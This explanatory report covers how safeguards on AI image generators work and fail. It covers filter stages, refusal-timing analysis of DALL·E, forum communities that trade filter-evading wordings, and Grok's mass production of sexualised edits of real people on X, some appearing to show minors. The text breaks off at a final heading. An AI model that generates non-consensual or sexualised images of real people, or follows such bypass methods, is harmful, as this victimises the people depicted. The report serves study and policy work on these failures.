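# What online prompt-sharing communities reveal about how image safeguards fail

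## How image generators are safeguarded, and where users share prompts and models

An AI image generator makes a picture from a written instruction, called a prompt. Most current generators can also edit a photo supplied with the prompt. The companies that offer them prohibit certain images, such as sexual images of real people made without their consent. They also build in safeguards, which are any measures meant to stop a generator from making or releasing a prohibited image. Getting a prohibited image despite the safeguards is called a bypass, and a bypass that relies on wording alone is often called a jailbreak.

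Much of this happens in public. People compare wordings on forums, post requests, and upload modified generators to sharing sites. Researchers and companies also attack safeguards to find weak points before others do, but they mostly use prompts they wrote or collected for the test, which may not match what ordinary users try. Interpreting either kind of evidence requires some knowledge of how a generator processes a request and what changes when users run it on their own computers.

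### What the rules forbid

Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, read the usage policies of seven model hubs, which are websites where users publish and download generators, and sorted everything that at least one hub prohibits or restricts into ten categories. The list includes sexual images of minors, likenesses of real people, gore, hate, self-harm, political misinformation, spam and intellectual property infringement. A count of "harmful" models can therefore include both a model that imitates a trademarked cartoon character and one for child abuse material, so it is hard to interpret without a breakdown by category.

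Public debate tends to confuse three of these kinds of content. Adult content, meaning sexual images of adults, is lawful in some countries and strictly forbidden in others, as Wang and colleagues note; where it is lawful, each platform decides whether to allow it. A deepfake is a synthetic image or video of an identifiable real person, and it may be anything from a birthday joke to a non-consensual intimate image. A non-consensual intimate image is a sexual or nude image of a real person, whether real or synthetic, that someone made or shared without that person's consent. Consent is therefore central to judging images of adults, but it is irrelevant to sexual images of children. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) points out that US law forbids anyone to possess or create child sexual abuse material, and the company's own ban applies whether or not AI produced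 any part of the image. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* likewise has separate entries for using a person's image without consent and for the sexual abuse or exploitation of children.

### One request through a hosted service

A hosted image generator runs on the provider's computers. The user sends text or a photo and gets a picture back, and the provider controls every step in between. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, describes the steps in one such service, though OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page already lists a card for version 2.6.

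An input filter first checks the request before any image is generated. In OpenAI's service, a language model compares the request with the company's policies and can refuse it. A second model, which handles both images and text, then checks everything that enters the image tool. It assesses the photo and instruction together because an ordinary photo and an ordinary-sounding instruction can combine to produce a malicious edit. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* also describes two older techniques that developers can use to check uploaded photos. Software can match an upload against lists of known abuse images, and classifiers can estimate whether an uncatalogued image is abusive.

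These safeguards check the prompt and the image, and neither shows whether the person pictured has consented. A woman editing her own holiday photo and a stranger who copied it from her profile can submit the same file with the same prompt. Input filters therefore lack the information needed to enforce Google's rule against using someone's image without consent. A provider can refuse a whole class of edits, which also blocks people editing photos of themselves, or it can allow those edits and let some abuse through.

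Many services then have a language model rewrite the prompt. Microsoft's *Prompt transformation*, a documentation page for the image generator DALL·E 3 on the company's cloud, gives two reasons: longer descriptions produce better pictures, and the rewriting instructions include safety guidance that steers requests away from public figures, trademarked characters and sexual, hateful or violent content. Customers could not turn the rewriting off, and the content filter ran afterwards, so it checked the revised prompt. OpenAI's *Image generation* guide shows that newer systems still revise prompts automatically, though it gives performance as the reason. The rewriter works only from text, before the picture exists, and the image model may interpret the revised prompt differently from the language model that wrote it.

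The image model then starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a picture that fits the prompt. This stage applies no rule to the request. Any limit on its output comes from training, because a model trained on little explicit material tends to produce it badly. OpenAI filters its training data partly for this reason, and removes sexual content involving minors.

The output filter examines the finished picture before the user receives it. It is the only check on the actual result, so it can catch a bad image that came from a harmless-looking prompt. But it has only the picture to judge. Face recognition can help with politicians and film stars, because a provider can keep reference pictures of them, but it is little help with a classmate or a former partner. The filter also cannot tell from the picture the true age of a person who looks about eighteen, or where the user means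 to post it.

A user loses very little when a request is refused, so providers also act against accounts. Google warns that repeated violations may lead to restrictions. OpenAI bans any user who tries to generate or upload child sexual abuse material and reports them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such reports. Account review can use a user's history, which filters for single requests lack, to spot patterns such as twenty near-identical requests refused in an hour. It is weaker at linking a user's old account to a new one. OpenAI acknowledges that some banned users return under new accounts, and it has an investigations team looking for them.

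For its system card, OpenAI tested its safeguards with prompts designed to produce prohibited images. With the larger of the two models in version 2.5, 77.0% of the prompts produced an acceptable image, the safeguards blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% produced a prohibited image that a user would have seen. The previous version let through 1.64%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Results varied widely by subject. The safeguards blocked 89.1% of the sexual prompts, whereas 87.7% of the hate prompts produced an acceptable image. OpenAI cautions that these figures apply to a fixed set of test prompts and do not show how often such requests arise in real use. A fixed set also does not cover users who slightly reword a refused prompt and try again.

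### How the filters of DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3 differed

Providers publish outlines of their safeguards but few details. Villa, Mirza and Pöpper (2025), in *Exposing the Guardrails*, worked out some of these for two OpenAI generators from the outside, largely by timing refusals. The time a refusal takes is a clue to which stage issued it, because a check against a list of words can finish almost at once, while a check on a finished picture must come after the picture is generated.

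DALL·E 2 refused 25 forbidden words and names within a quarter of a second every time, which suggests it used a blocklist, a list of banned terms. It also refused altered versions of these words, but took longer. It evidently ran a slower check as well, which Villa and colleagues think compared the meaning of a prompt with known bad topics.

DALL·E 3's fastest refusal took just over a second, compared with 0.14 seconds for the older system. Most of its refusals came within five seconds, but a small cluster came at about 12.5 seconds, slightly later than most successful images. The early refusals are consistent with a language model that rewrites or refuses the prompt, followed by a text filter, and the late ones with an output filter. The same prompt sometimes passed and sometimes failed, which the team attributes to the language model's randomness.

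That language model also worked as a safeguard by toning prompts down, so the user still got a picture, but a milder one than they had asked for. Villa and colleagues used OpenAI's tool for rating harmful text to score 33 hostile English prompts that DALL·E 3 had accepted, before and after the rewriting. The median score fell by 84%.

Of 84 hostile prompts that the team sent to both DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3, the newer system refused 11 that the older one accepted, but accepted 8 that the older one refused. An upgrade can therefore allow prompts that the previous version blocked, and a prompt that fails on one generator may work on another.

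All of this is inferred from outside, as Villa and colleagues acknowledge, and it concerns older systems that are now out of service. Microsoft retired DALL·E 3 on March 4, 2026, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists May 12, 2026 as the date both generators left its programming interface. The timings and word lists no longer apply, but the general layout, with checks on the text, on the prompt as it passes to the model, and on the finished picture, is still recognisable in the 2026 system card.

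### What changes when the user runs the model

An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and modify. The downloaded files contain the model's weights, which are the millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training. Stable Diffusion, released in August 2022, made such models popular, partly because it ran on fairly modest hardware.

Once the files are on a user's own computer, the user controls every stage. No provider can read the prompt, force it to be rewritten or close the user's account. Developers can ship a filter with the model, and Stable Diffusion came with one that checked finished images. According to an earlier study summarised by Villa and colleagues, it mainly targeted sexual content and often let violent or political images pass. But a filter on the user's machine works only as long as the user leaves it in place. The only safeguards that reliably come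 with the download are those that developers created by leaving material out of the training data or by training the model's weights.

Harmful material is hard to keep out of training data. *Civiverse* (De Rosa Palmini, Wagner and Cetinic, 2024) notes that child sexual abuse material was found in LAION-5B, a huge public collection of captioned web images, and that all the LAION datasets went offline temporarily as a result. Anyone with a model's weights can also undo an omission by training the model further.

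Users routinely modify image models for many purposes. The base model is the general-purpose model they start from, such as Stable Diffusion XL or FLUX.1. A checkpoint is a complete set of weights saved at some point in training, such as the full set someone publishes after training a base model further on watercolours. An adapter is a much smaller file that adds one new subject or style to a base model and can't be used without it.

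The most common type of adapter is the LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. A model stores its weights in large grids of numbers, and retraining a 1,000 by 1,000 grid W means adjusting a million numbers. LoRA training leaves W unchanged and learns two smaller grids, B (1,000 by 8) and A (8 by 1,000). Their product, BA, is a full-sized grid of corrections that is added to W. Together, B and A hold 16,000 numbers, 1.6% as many as W, so the file is small enough to make, copy and upload again elsewhere with ease, whether it reproduces a painter's brushwork or one person's face.

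An adapter is also hard to inspect because it contains only numbers, not pictures. A hub's moderators therefore have to rely largely on the uploader's title, tags, description and sample images. Wang and colleagues used the same information to count nearly 24,000 downloadable models advertised for something that at least one hub restricts.

### Red-teaming and threat models

Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs try to make a system's safeguards fail. Testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that yield an image judged to be prohibited. OpenAI explains that because US law forbids anyone to create child sexual abuse material, it is illegal to red-team a model with it, even in simulated form. Testers therefore cannot ask a model for this material, the most harmful kind, and count the results, as they can with gore. OpenAI supports legislation that would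 protect responsible testing and reporting.

Every test also rests on a threat model, a statement of who might misuse a system, what they want, what they can do and what they can spend. Villa and colleagues assume an attacker who reaches DALL·E only through its official interfaces, can send unlimited requests, and wants to spread disinformation or harass people. The targets must appear often enough in the training data for the model to depict them, so they are mostly famous people. Wang and colleagues instead consider people whom OpenAI's input filters don't affect: developers who adapt open-weight models for prohibited purposes, publish them on hubs against the rules and earn money from them, and the individuals and businesses that use those models.

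Threat models also become outdated as image generators gain abilities. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025), DALL·E 3's successor produces photorealistic results and can transform input images. Users who have a photo of their target are therefore no longer limited to famous people.

### Where users leave traces

Evidence about what users really do comes from several sorts of place, and each records a different part of the activity.

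Model hubs show what people make and offer. Hugging Face hosts AI models of every kind, while Civitai specialises in images and lets users generate pictures on the site as well as exchange models and adapters. Civitai is useful to researchers because a posted image often carries its prompt and the names of the model and adapters used to make it. De Rosa Palmini and colleagues collected the records of 6.5 million such images from October 2023 to April 2024. Over those seven months, the share that the site rated above its equivalent of a PG-13 film rating rose from 55% to 73%. The ratings measure how explicit or disturbing an image is, not whether it is illegal, since they exist to sort material that the site displays. The collection covers only what users chose to post, and pictures made at home and uploaded later may lack a prompt.

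In discussion forums and chat groups, members ask for help, compare prompt wordings and report what a service has begun to refuse. One public forum community for AI-made sexual images had tens of thousands of members by the time Villa and colleagues wrote. Forums are better documented because anyone can read old threads, while many chat groups are invitation-only and leave outsiders little to check. In both, a post is only a claim about a generator, and the image that would support it is often missing.

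Public feeds come closest to a record of how people use image generators. On some social networks, a user can send a request to an image generator in a reply, and the generator posts its picture underneath. The request, original photo and result then appear together in public with a time and an account name, which hubs and forums don't usually offer.

Much of what people share in all these places is lawful. Anime characters, landscapes, camera effects and legal pornography appear alongside material that breaks the rules, and someone who starts a forum thread about a refused prompt may have made an ordinary request that a filter blocked by mistake.

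## How forum users find and pass on wordings that get through filters

When an image generator refuses a prompt, the user seldom learns which check blocked it or which words triggered it, so the obvious response is to reword the prompt and try again. A person working alone may give up after a few attempts, but on a forum hundreds of people can try different wordings and compare results, and only one of them needs to find a wording that works.

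The process tends to run in a cycle. Members send many variants of a prohibited request. Most fail, some produce a milder picture than the user wanted, and eventually one gets through. The successful user posts the picture, sometimes with the prompt, or shares the prompt when others ask. Other members copy the wording, change the subject and post their results, which also shows whether the method works more than once. Sooner or later the provider finds out, from its own monitoring or from a journalist, and changes the filter. Members then complain that the prompt has stopped working and start looking for a new one.

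People shared wordings that got past chatbot filters before they did the same for image generators. In April 2023, Fortune (2023) described a website where visitors could add prompts for jailbreaking chatbots, try other people's, and vote on how well they worked. Newcomers could use the votes to skip prompts that had failed for others. The wider community included anonymous Reddit users, tech workers and university professors, so an interest in jailbreaks does not by itself show an intent to abuse anyone.

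### The 4chan challenge of January 2024

One of the best-documented examples began on 4chan, an anonymous message board. In late January 2024, sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread widely on X, and Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, traced them to a 4chan thread. According to The New York Times' *Fake and Explicit Images of Taylor Swift Started on 4chan, Study Says* (2024), users in the thread were encouraged to get past the safeguards of DALL·E, Microsoft Designer and Bing Image Creator, and to share tips. Bloomberg's *Taylor Swift Deepfakes Originated From AI Challenge, Report Says* adds that users had spent weeks in daily competitions to find words and phrases that would defeat the filters and produce sexual images of famous women.

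Users complimented each other's successful pictures and asked for the prompts. One complained that a prompt had produced a tamer picture than intended, which showed others that the wording only partly worked. The community made pictures of many other actresses, singers and politicians more often than of Swift.

The first sexual image of Swift appeared in the thread on January 6. Similar images reached Telegram 11 days later and X a day after that. One stayed on X for 17 hours and drew more than 45 million views. On January 25 the technology news site 404 Media reported that people on 4chan and in a Telegram channel were using Designer to make such pictures. Microsoft then added protections to the tool, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift*. The fix came about three weeks after the first picture appeared in the thread, although nobody has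 shown that a single wording worked throughout.

It is less certain which service made the viral images. SiliconANGLE (2024) wrote that Designer "appears to have been used", while Microsoft said it was still investigating. OpenAI said that neither ChatGPT nor its programming interface had produced them, according to CBS News' *Fake and graphic images of Taylor Swift started with AI challenge*. This doesn't rule out an OpenAI model running inside another company's product. Microsoft's image tools used DALL·E, but Microsoft was responsible for the safeguards in them.

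The new protections included stronger filtering of prompt text, and they had an effect. B&T's *X-Rated AI-Generated Taylor Swift Images Force Microsoft, X Into Changes* cites users' complaints that prompts for several celebrities now produced only generic women who resembled them. But people were still asking for images of Swift on January 30. Cristina López G., then an analyst at Graphika, said that in this community "new restrictions are seen as just another obstacle to 'defeat'".

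These users had other ways to get such pictures. Stable Diffusion had been available to download for more than a year. An earlier Graphika report, *A Revealing Picture* (Lakatos, 2023), identified 34 providers of synthetic "undressing" images that together had attracted over 24 million unique visitors. Many people still spent weeks trying to get past mainstream filters, which supports Graphika's view that beating the filters was part of the attraction. Convenience may also explain some of it, since Microsoft's generator was powerful and free, and didn't have to run on the user's own computer.

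### A Reddit forum and a Telegram group

The second case concerns r/ChatGPTJailbreak, a Reddit forum with over 200,000 followers. Reddit banned it in December 2025 after the magazine WIRED asked about bikini deepfakes made with Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT. The Star (2025), a Kenyan newspaper, summarises one exchange that WIRED verified. A user posted a photo of a woman in a sari and asked others to make her appear in a bikini, and another user replied with a deepfake. Because the request included her photo, she did not need to be famous, unlike the targets of the 4chan challenge. Reddit's safety team removed both posts after WIRED pointed them out. A spokesperson said the site's rules prohibit non-consensual intimate media.

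WIRED also ran its own small test and found that basic English prompts could turn photos of fully dressed women into bikini deepfakes. Besides clever wordings, then, newcomers can also learn from a forum that a plain request will work, and on which service. Those who lack the confidence to try can find people there who will make the picture for them. The follower count doesn't show how many members did any of this, because the forum's name covers jailbreaks in general and following a forum takes one click.

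Reddit's ban closed a forum where members met and removed a large public collection of advice. Members still had the prompts they had already copied, and the ban did not change Gemini or ChatGPT. A forum ban slows the spread of new wordings, while a provider that blocks a wording stops it for everyone who uses that service, including people who learned it elsewhere.

The third case is a Telegram group whose members look for ways round the safeguards of AI generators. In January 2026 Emanuel Maiberg of 404 Media wrote that he had followed it "for a couple of years". According to Pixel Envy's blog post *The Telegram Group Jailbreaking Grok*, which quotes his article, members used their discoveries mostly to harass, abuse and bully women. Maiberg judged from the methods he saw in the group that some companies prevent this abuse better than others, and that the problem with Grok, the chatbot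 and image generator built into X, would get worse before it got better. This is one reporter's impression, not a count, but unlike someone running a one-off test, he had watched the same group through several generations of products.

Indicator, a publication about digital deception, reported that members shared tips as well as finished pictures. One member objected to users on X openly asking Grok to edit women's photos. He feared that so much public use would ruin the method for everybody and wanted it kept to private groups.

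His complaint reflects a conflict within the cycle, since posting a method brings praise and lets other people test and improve it, but also reveals it to the provider. Users who most want to keep a method working have reason to share it with few people. The prompts that circulate in public may therefore be the ones that providers block soonest, while others stay in use longer in private. In both the 4chan and Reddit cases, a company acted after journalists had published or asked questions. That may partly reflect which cases become known, because reporters are unlikely to cover a wording that a provider quietly blocks within a day.

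### Why a blocked wording is easy to replace

Filters respond more to a prompt's wording than to its purpose. Members of the 4chan thread said openly what they were trying to make, but a generator's input filter received each prompt separately and without the thread. A word list fails when someone describes the same picture in words that aren't on the list. A language model that assesses meaning catches more rewordings, but it still has to infer the purpose from a sentence or two written by someone who wants to hide it.

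An output filter avoids part of this problem because it can detect a nude image whatever words produced it. It is less useful against bikini deepfakes, because swimwear shops make similar pictures and an image doesn't show whether the person in it consented.

A product's design affects how much users can experiment with it. Maiberg described sexual images of real people as "the cost of doing business with AI image generators". Pixel Envy disagrees, arguing that companies choose how much freedom to offer. A text box accepts any sentence in any language, so users can keep trying new wordings indefinitely. A tool that only removes unwanted objects from photos gives them far less room to experiment. This argument correctly identifies a source of the weakness, but a general-purpose generator cannot restrict users that tightly without losing most of its uses.

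Rules also differ between services. OpenAI said in 2024 that it denied requests for explicit content and requests that named a public figure. Grok's terms of service, as quoted in Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026), warn that suggestive or coarse input may lead to sexual or violent responses. A user refused by one service may therefore need no bypass on another, and a forum is a quick way to find out which service that is. In July 2026 the security company Mindgard reported that one simple prompt produced graphic sexual and violent images on both ChatGPT and Grok. Mindgard said that success could take several attempts, and Grok repeatedly refused the prompt when Axios tried it.

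Finding a wording that gets through may take an evening and put the user's account at risk, but once it is published, someone else can copy it in a minute. The copy may fail at first, since generators can accept and refuse the same prompt on different occasions, as Villa and colleagues found with DALL·E 3. But a user who has seen other people's results knows that it is worth trying again. Threat models can estimate how quickly many small chances of success add up.

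Sharing a working prompt helps more people than making pictures on request, because anyone who reads the prompt can use it, while each picture takes a skilled user some time. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) collected 80,366 posts made between January 27 and March 8, 2026, on a 4chan board where people ask for sexual images. They found 16,876 requests for AI-made sexual images of real people and could match only 22.6% of them to a reply. The true share is probably higher, because the team matched pictures by face recognition, which misses unclear faces. Even so, most people who asked seem to have got nothing.

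### Motives

Everything known about why people find and share these wordings comes from what they post. Graphika's case that the challenge motivates them is fairly strong, because the 4chan thread set out a contest and its members behaved as if they were in one. Such people treat a new filter as a new puzzle, so a patch may bring them back instead of driving them away.

By 2026, "challenge" could mean something else. In *High risk, small platforms*, Oehmig (2026) studied 7,616 English-language 4chan posts from the previous three months for ISD, a research organisation that works on extremism. Some requests presented the task as a challenge and the woman as a test subject. Requesters may write this only to flatter a skilled stranger into doing the work. If so, it tells us little about the motive of either person.

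Bypassing mainstream filters had also become a smaller part of the activity. López G. (2026) reports in *Abusing Athletes* that 4chan users had adapted to stronger moderation by turning to adapters, which they can run on their own computers. Cui and colleagues saw only a few cases of people bypassing the safeguards of general-purpose services, though the board they studied is used more for requests than for technical discussion. The pleasure of beating a filter can hardly explain why people make images with models that have no filters.

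Status explains more of the later material. Users called the people who made images "wizards", and Oehmig counted 777 uses of that word or its short form. Some users openly offered praise in exchange for pictures. Admiration was common in the posts Oehmig gathered by searching for terms such as "deepfake", but the counts don't measure how much it mattered to the people admired.

Cui and colleagues identified 61 users who posted under a recognisable name and had each shared at least five abusive images or videos. Together these users accounted for about a fifth of the 24,105 items in the study. Since 91% of posts on the board are anonymous, choosing a name suggests that a person wants to be remembered. Seventeen of the 61 also taught others, with advice on hardware, prompts and training adapters, which is more consistent with enjoying being the expert than with guarding a rare skill.

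Some of them also wanted money. They put contact details in their posts or usernames and appeared to use free pictures to advertise paid work on private platforms. Being well known helps these users attract business, so it is hard to tell whether they are seeking status or profit.

Sexual interest is the most obvious motive and the one these studies examine least, inferring it from the pictures people ask for. It must account for much of the demand, but a request for a nude reads much the same whether the person wants to look at it, show it to friends or send it to the woman's employer.

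Oehmig found posts in which users admitted to harassment. Some presented a woman's distress as the goal, and others demanded humiliating scenes or treated the image as retaliation. One poster said the aim was to get back at a woman's husband. Other posts argued that women who put photos of themselves online had consented to whatever followed. People may write such things to justify what they already wanted to do, so the posts are better evidence of what the community accepts than of each member's original motive.

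It is also unclear how often users know the women they target. Three quarters of the requests in the study by Cui and colleagues concerned people who were not famous, and the team concludes that users mostly target their own social circles. Some makers asked requesters how they knew the woman, which fits that reading. But the team's software only separated celebrities from everyone else, so it grouped a user's colleague with a stranger whose photo the user found online.

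Not all of this activity is sexual. In October 2023, Bellingcat's *The Folly of DALL-E* reported that 4chan users were making antisemitic propaganda with Bing Image Creator, and that people on several far-right forums were sharing strategies. Propagandists leave plenty of evidence because they want their pictures to spread as widely as possible, whereas someone who wants to hurt one particular woman needs only one convincing picture and has no reason to tell a forum how they made it.

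## Photo editing on X in the winter of 2025–26

At the end of 2025, users of the social network X asked the chatbot Grok in plain words to undress people in photos or put them in bikinis. They tagged Grok in replies to photos that other people had posted, mostly of women, and Grok posted the edited picture in the same thread, where anyone could see it. Unlike forum users, X users did not have to find a wording that worked or someone who knew one.

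Neither the feature nor the abuse was new. Grok became available in public replies on March 7, 2025, according to *Asking Grok* (2026), a study of how people use the chatbot in conversations. Two months later, 404 Media reported that Grok would publicly edit photos on X to remove women's clothes, in an article that *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a survey of the technology behind non-consensual intimate images, cites. In August, Elon Musk's company xAI, which made Grok and owned X, added a "spicy mode" for adult content to Grok's website. Requests on X to undress people then grew throughout December, according to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European non-profit AI Forensics.

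X gave users a new photo-editing feature on December 29, according to a report from The Independent carried by Newswav. Two days later, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. In the New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) trace the surge of interest to Musk's post. Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images from December 31 to January 8, about 14 times the 311,762 it posted in the previous nine days. Because the feature and Musk's post came so close together, these totals can't show how much each contributed to the increase.

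### Why it took so little effort

Someone who wants to abuse a stranger's photo on an ordinary hosted service has to save the photo, upload it, get a request past the filters and find somewhere to post the result. On X, a user could do all of this with one short reply. The photo was already on the network, image generation was free until January 8, and the edited picture appeared under the original post, where the woman pictured and her followers could see it.

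Other people could also learn from the replies, because each request appeared beside its result. A reader could copy the wording and immediately use it under another photo. Forum members can keep a method to themselves, but every successful request on X was public. AI Forensics contrasts this with standalone chatbots, whose pictures stay private unless the user shares them.

Grok's default limits were also weak. AI Forensics found that users got these images with simple, direct requests, without needing to circumvent anything. Besides sexual images, Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed*, the first AI Forensics report on the episode, found Nazi and Islamic State propaganda, some of which users had requested so openly that a basic input filter should have caught it. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites a Washington Post report, based on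 internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

X knew which account had posted a photo and which account was asking to edit it, a clue about consent that most hosted services lack. In Bouchaud's sample, 95.3% of the posts that mentioned Grok were replies, and 97.5% of those were replies to someone else. These figures cover every kind of mention, including ordinary questions, and a request to edit a photo from another account isn't proof of abuse, since people also joke about pictures of politicians and footballers. Still, X could have blocked revealing edits of photos from other people's accounts without working out who was in them. A determined user could have evaded this rule, but would have needed more than one reply to do so.

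### What users asked for and what Grok produced

On January 2, Bouchaud collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok and 20,000 images posted by Grok's account, all from December 25 to January 1, without filtering by content. A language model classified at least a quarter of the posts as requests for images. Google's Gemini model then labeled whether each image showed a person, the person's apparent age and gender, and whether they wore minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini. It found people in minimal attire in 53% of the images, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. Bouchaud checked 100 images by hand and got the same proportions.

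Gemini recognised a public figure in only 6% of the images, and those it recognised most often were men, including Donald Trump, Musk and several footballers. The model would miss a minor influencer, but the low percentage still suggests that most targets were ordinary users, unlike the actresses and singers targeted in the 4chan challenge. The requesters seem to have been mostly men. AI Forensics puts the proportion at 83%, though only 30.2% of the requesters' profile pictures showed a face from which software could guess gender.

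Bouchaud found that 2% of the images showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger, a group that includes 18-year-olds, who are adults, and children in ordinary clothes. Bouchaud checked this group of about 400 pictures by hand and found 30 that showed girls or young women in minimal attire, some of them very young. Most of the other cases involved teenagers who had posted pictures of themselves and asked Grok for a harmless change. Other users then asked for degrading or sexual changes underneath, and Grok made those too.

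*Grok’d*, by the research organisation Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), analyses requests rather than pictures. It covers about 1,600 requests for abusive edits from a single hour on January 7, 2026. Women were the targets of 72% of the requests, and 98% of those were sexual. Of the requests about men, 66% were sexual, and many were meant to humiliate them, sometimes with racial caricatures.

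More than half of the requests used similar or repeated language, and dozens were nearly identical. CIR concludes that X could easily have detected and blocked them without disrupting other uses. However, its analysts had to collect posts by keyword, which tends to select similar posts, so requests on X were probably more varied than those in the sample. CIR expects users to look for ways around any such block. But people who copy a sentence from someone else's reply put very little effort into the request, and some of them would presumably have given up at the first refusal.

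### Why the totals differ

Three other counts estimated how many sexual images Grok was producing. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports one by Genevieve Oh, a social media and deepfake researcher, who analysed 24 hours of the account's pictures. Conger and colleagues took their total of 4.4 million images from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. They ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, one to find women and another to identify sexual images, and reviewed a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit, classified a random sample with help from AI. It then scaled the result up to a total of 4.6 million images, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

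| Count | Period | Images examined | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | December 25 to January 1 | 20,000 | People in minimal attire | 53% of images |
| Oh | 24 hours in early January | One day's output | Sexually suggestive or undressing images | About 6,700 an hour |
| Conger and colleagues | December 31 to January 8 | 525,000 | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
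| CCDH | December 29 to January 8 | 20,000 | Sexualised images of women, men or children | 65%, or 3.0 million |

The estimates of 1.8 million and 3.0 million differ mainly because the teams counted different things. CCDH included men and children, and it treated any picture of a person in underwear or swimwear as sexual. According to the report in Newswav, almost two million of CCDH's three million images showed women, which is close to the newspaper's 1.8 million. Bouchaud's numbers are also close to the newspaper's. If 81% of the 53% were women, then women in minimal attire made up about 43% of all images, compared with the newspaper's 41%. Because the three teams used different software and samples, this agreement makes the figure for women the most reliable of the set.

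The difference in dates matters less, because CCDH's two extra days came before the surge and added only about 200,000 images to its total. Oh's rate for a single day works out at about 160,000 images, while the newspaper's estimate averages 200,000 a day and CCDH's about 270,000. Use changed so fast that a single day can easily differ from the average over a longer period.

CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and estimated from them that Grok had made more than 23,000. With so few cases, chance alone could move that estimate by about a fifth in either direction, and judging age from a picture adds more error. Vergnolle writes that Grok generated "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. This treats the estimate as a minimum and applies a legal term to CCDH's broader category, which includes images of children in swimwear.

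None of these counts measured consent, so they include revealing pictures that people requested of themselves, pictures of invented characters, and jokes such as Musk's own bikini picture. The number of non-consensual images is therefore lower than the totals, though probably not by much, given how rarely people tagged Grok under their own posts. Even a small part of 1.8 million would be large by earlier standards. Conger and colleagues note that one of the biggest forums for sexual deepfakes, now closed, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Those videos took more work than a reply on X, so the comparison mostly shows how much easier such material had become to make.

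### What X changed in January

Musk and X first held users responsible. On January 3 Musk said that people who made illegal content with Grok would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content", and X's safety account said much the same. This warning did little about pictures of adults in bikinis, which may be abusive but are not illegal everywhere. On January 6 X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced the highest engagement in the company's history without mentioning the images.

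On January 8 (January 9 in Europe), X limited image generation by Grok's account to paying subscribers. AI Forensics found that verified users' share of the images rose from 22% before the change to virtually all of them afterwards. If nobody had subscribed to keep generating images, the restriction alone would have cut output by nearly four fifths, and Conger and colleagues confirm that the number of images fell significantly. AI Forensics objected that X had made money from the restriction and left the capability in place. CIR was also critical but saw one advantage, which was that paying users are easier to identify and need new billing details to return after a ban.

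The content of the images also changed. In another sample that AI Forensics took on January 13 and 14, fewer than 10% of images showed people in minimal attire, down from around half. A paywall reduces the number of requests but would not by itself change what the remaining users ask for, so AI Forensics concluded that X had introduced some safeguards.

On January 14, X announced that it had "implemented technological measures" and that nobody, including subscribers, could now use the Grok account to put real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis. Most of the decline had evidently happened by then, so either X had switched on the new filters before announcing them or something else also contributed. Two weeks of bad publicity may have discouraged some users. By January 14, Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked Grok, and authorities in France, Britain and California had opened investigations.

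Conger and colleagues found that, with the new filters, Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still dressed women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. One would expect this gap if the safeguard was tied to particular garments instead of the purpose of the edit. Even so, the improvement was large and took less than two weeks. X could have made it in May 2025, when the first reports appeared, which suggests that the obstacle was not mainly technical.

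### The website and the app

The January limits applied to Grok's account on X. On Grok's own website and mobile app, which include the image and video generator Grok Imagine, people could generate sexual content in private. On January 7, WIRED and AI Forensics reported that users of the website were generating content showing full nudity and sexual acts, far more explicit than anything the account posted on X. Euronews (2026) reports that after January 14, users whom X refused could go to the website or Grok Imagine instead.

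Checks on who was using these services were weak. CIR found that the website required no login, bank card or identification, and that its only age check was a tick box. A CIR staff member uploaded a childhood photo of themselves and got back an edited version in a bikini. Common Sense Media (2026), an organisation that rates media for families, tested the app, the website and the X account using accounts for users aged 13 to 17. It found that the website did not check ages, while the app relied on users to state their own age.

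AI Forensics also analysed 2,000 user conversations with Grok on January 19 and found that the overwhelming majority contained nudity or sexual activity. Some appeared to show minors, and it reported those to the French authorities. It didn't explain in its brief how it chose the conversations, so the result shows what the service could still produce, not what a typical user asked for. Nobody could sample private use as Bouchaud had sampled public posts. The fall to below 10% therefore applies only to one access point, and the count would have missed people who moved to the website or app.

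The split between access points also complicates enforcement. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. AI Forensics reads it as covering Grok on X but not Grok's website or app, and CIR sees a similar gap in Britain's Online Safety Act. Vergnolle divides Grok into three variants and argues that it is either part of X's service or a related system, and that X should have assessed it. X's three annual risk reports did not assess Grok, and one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material on X a "low risk item".

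### Later tests and legal action

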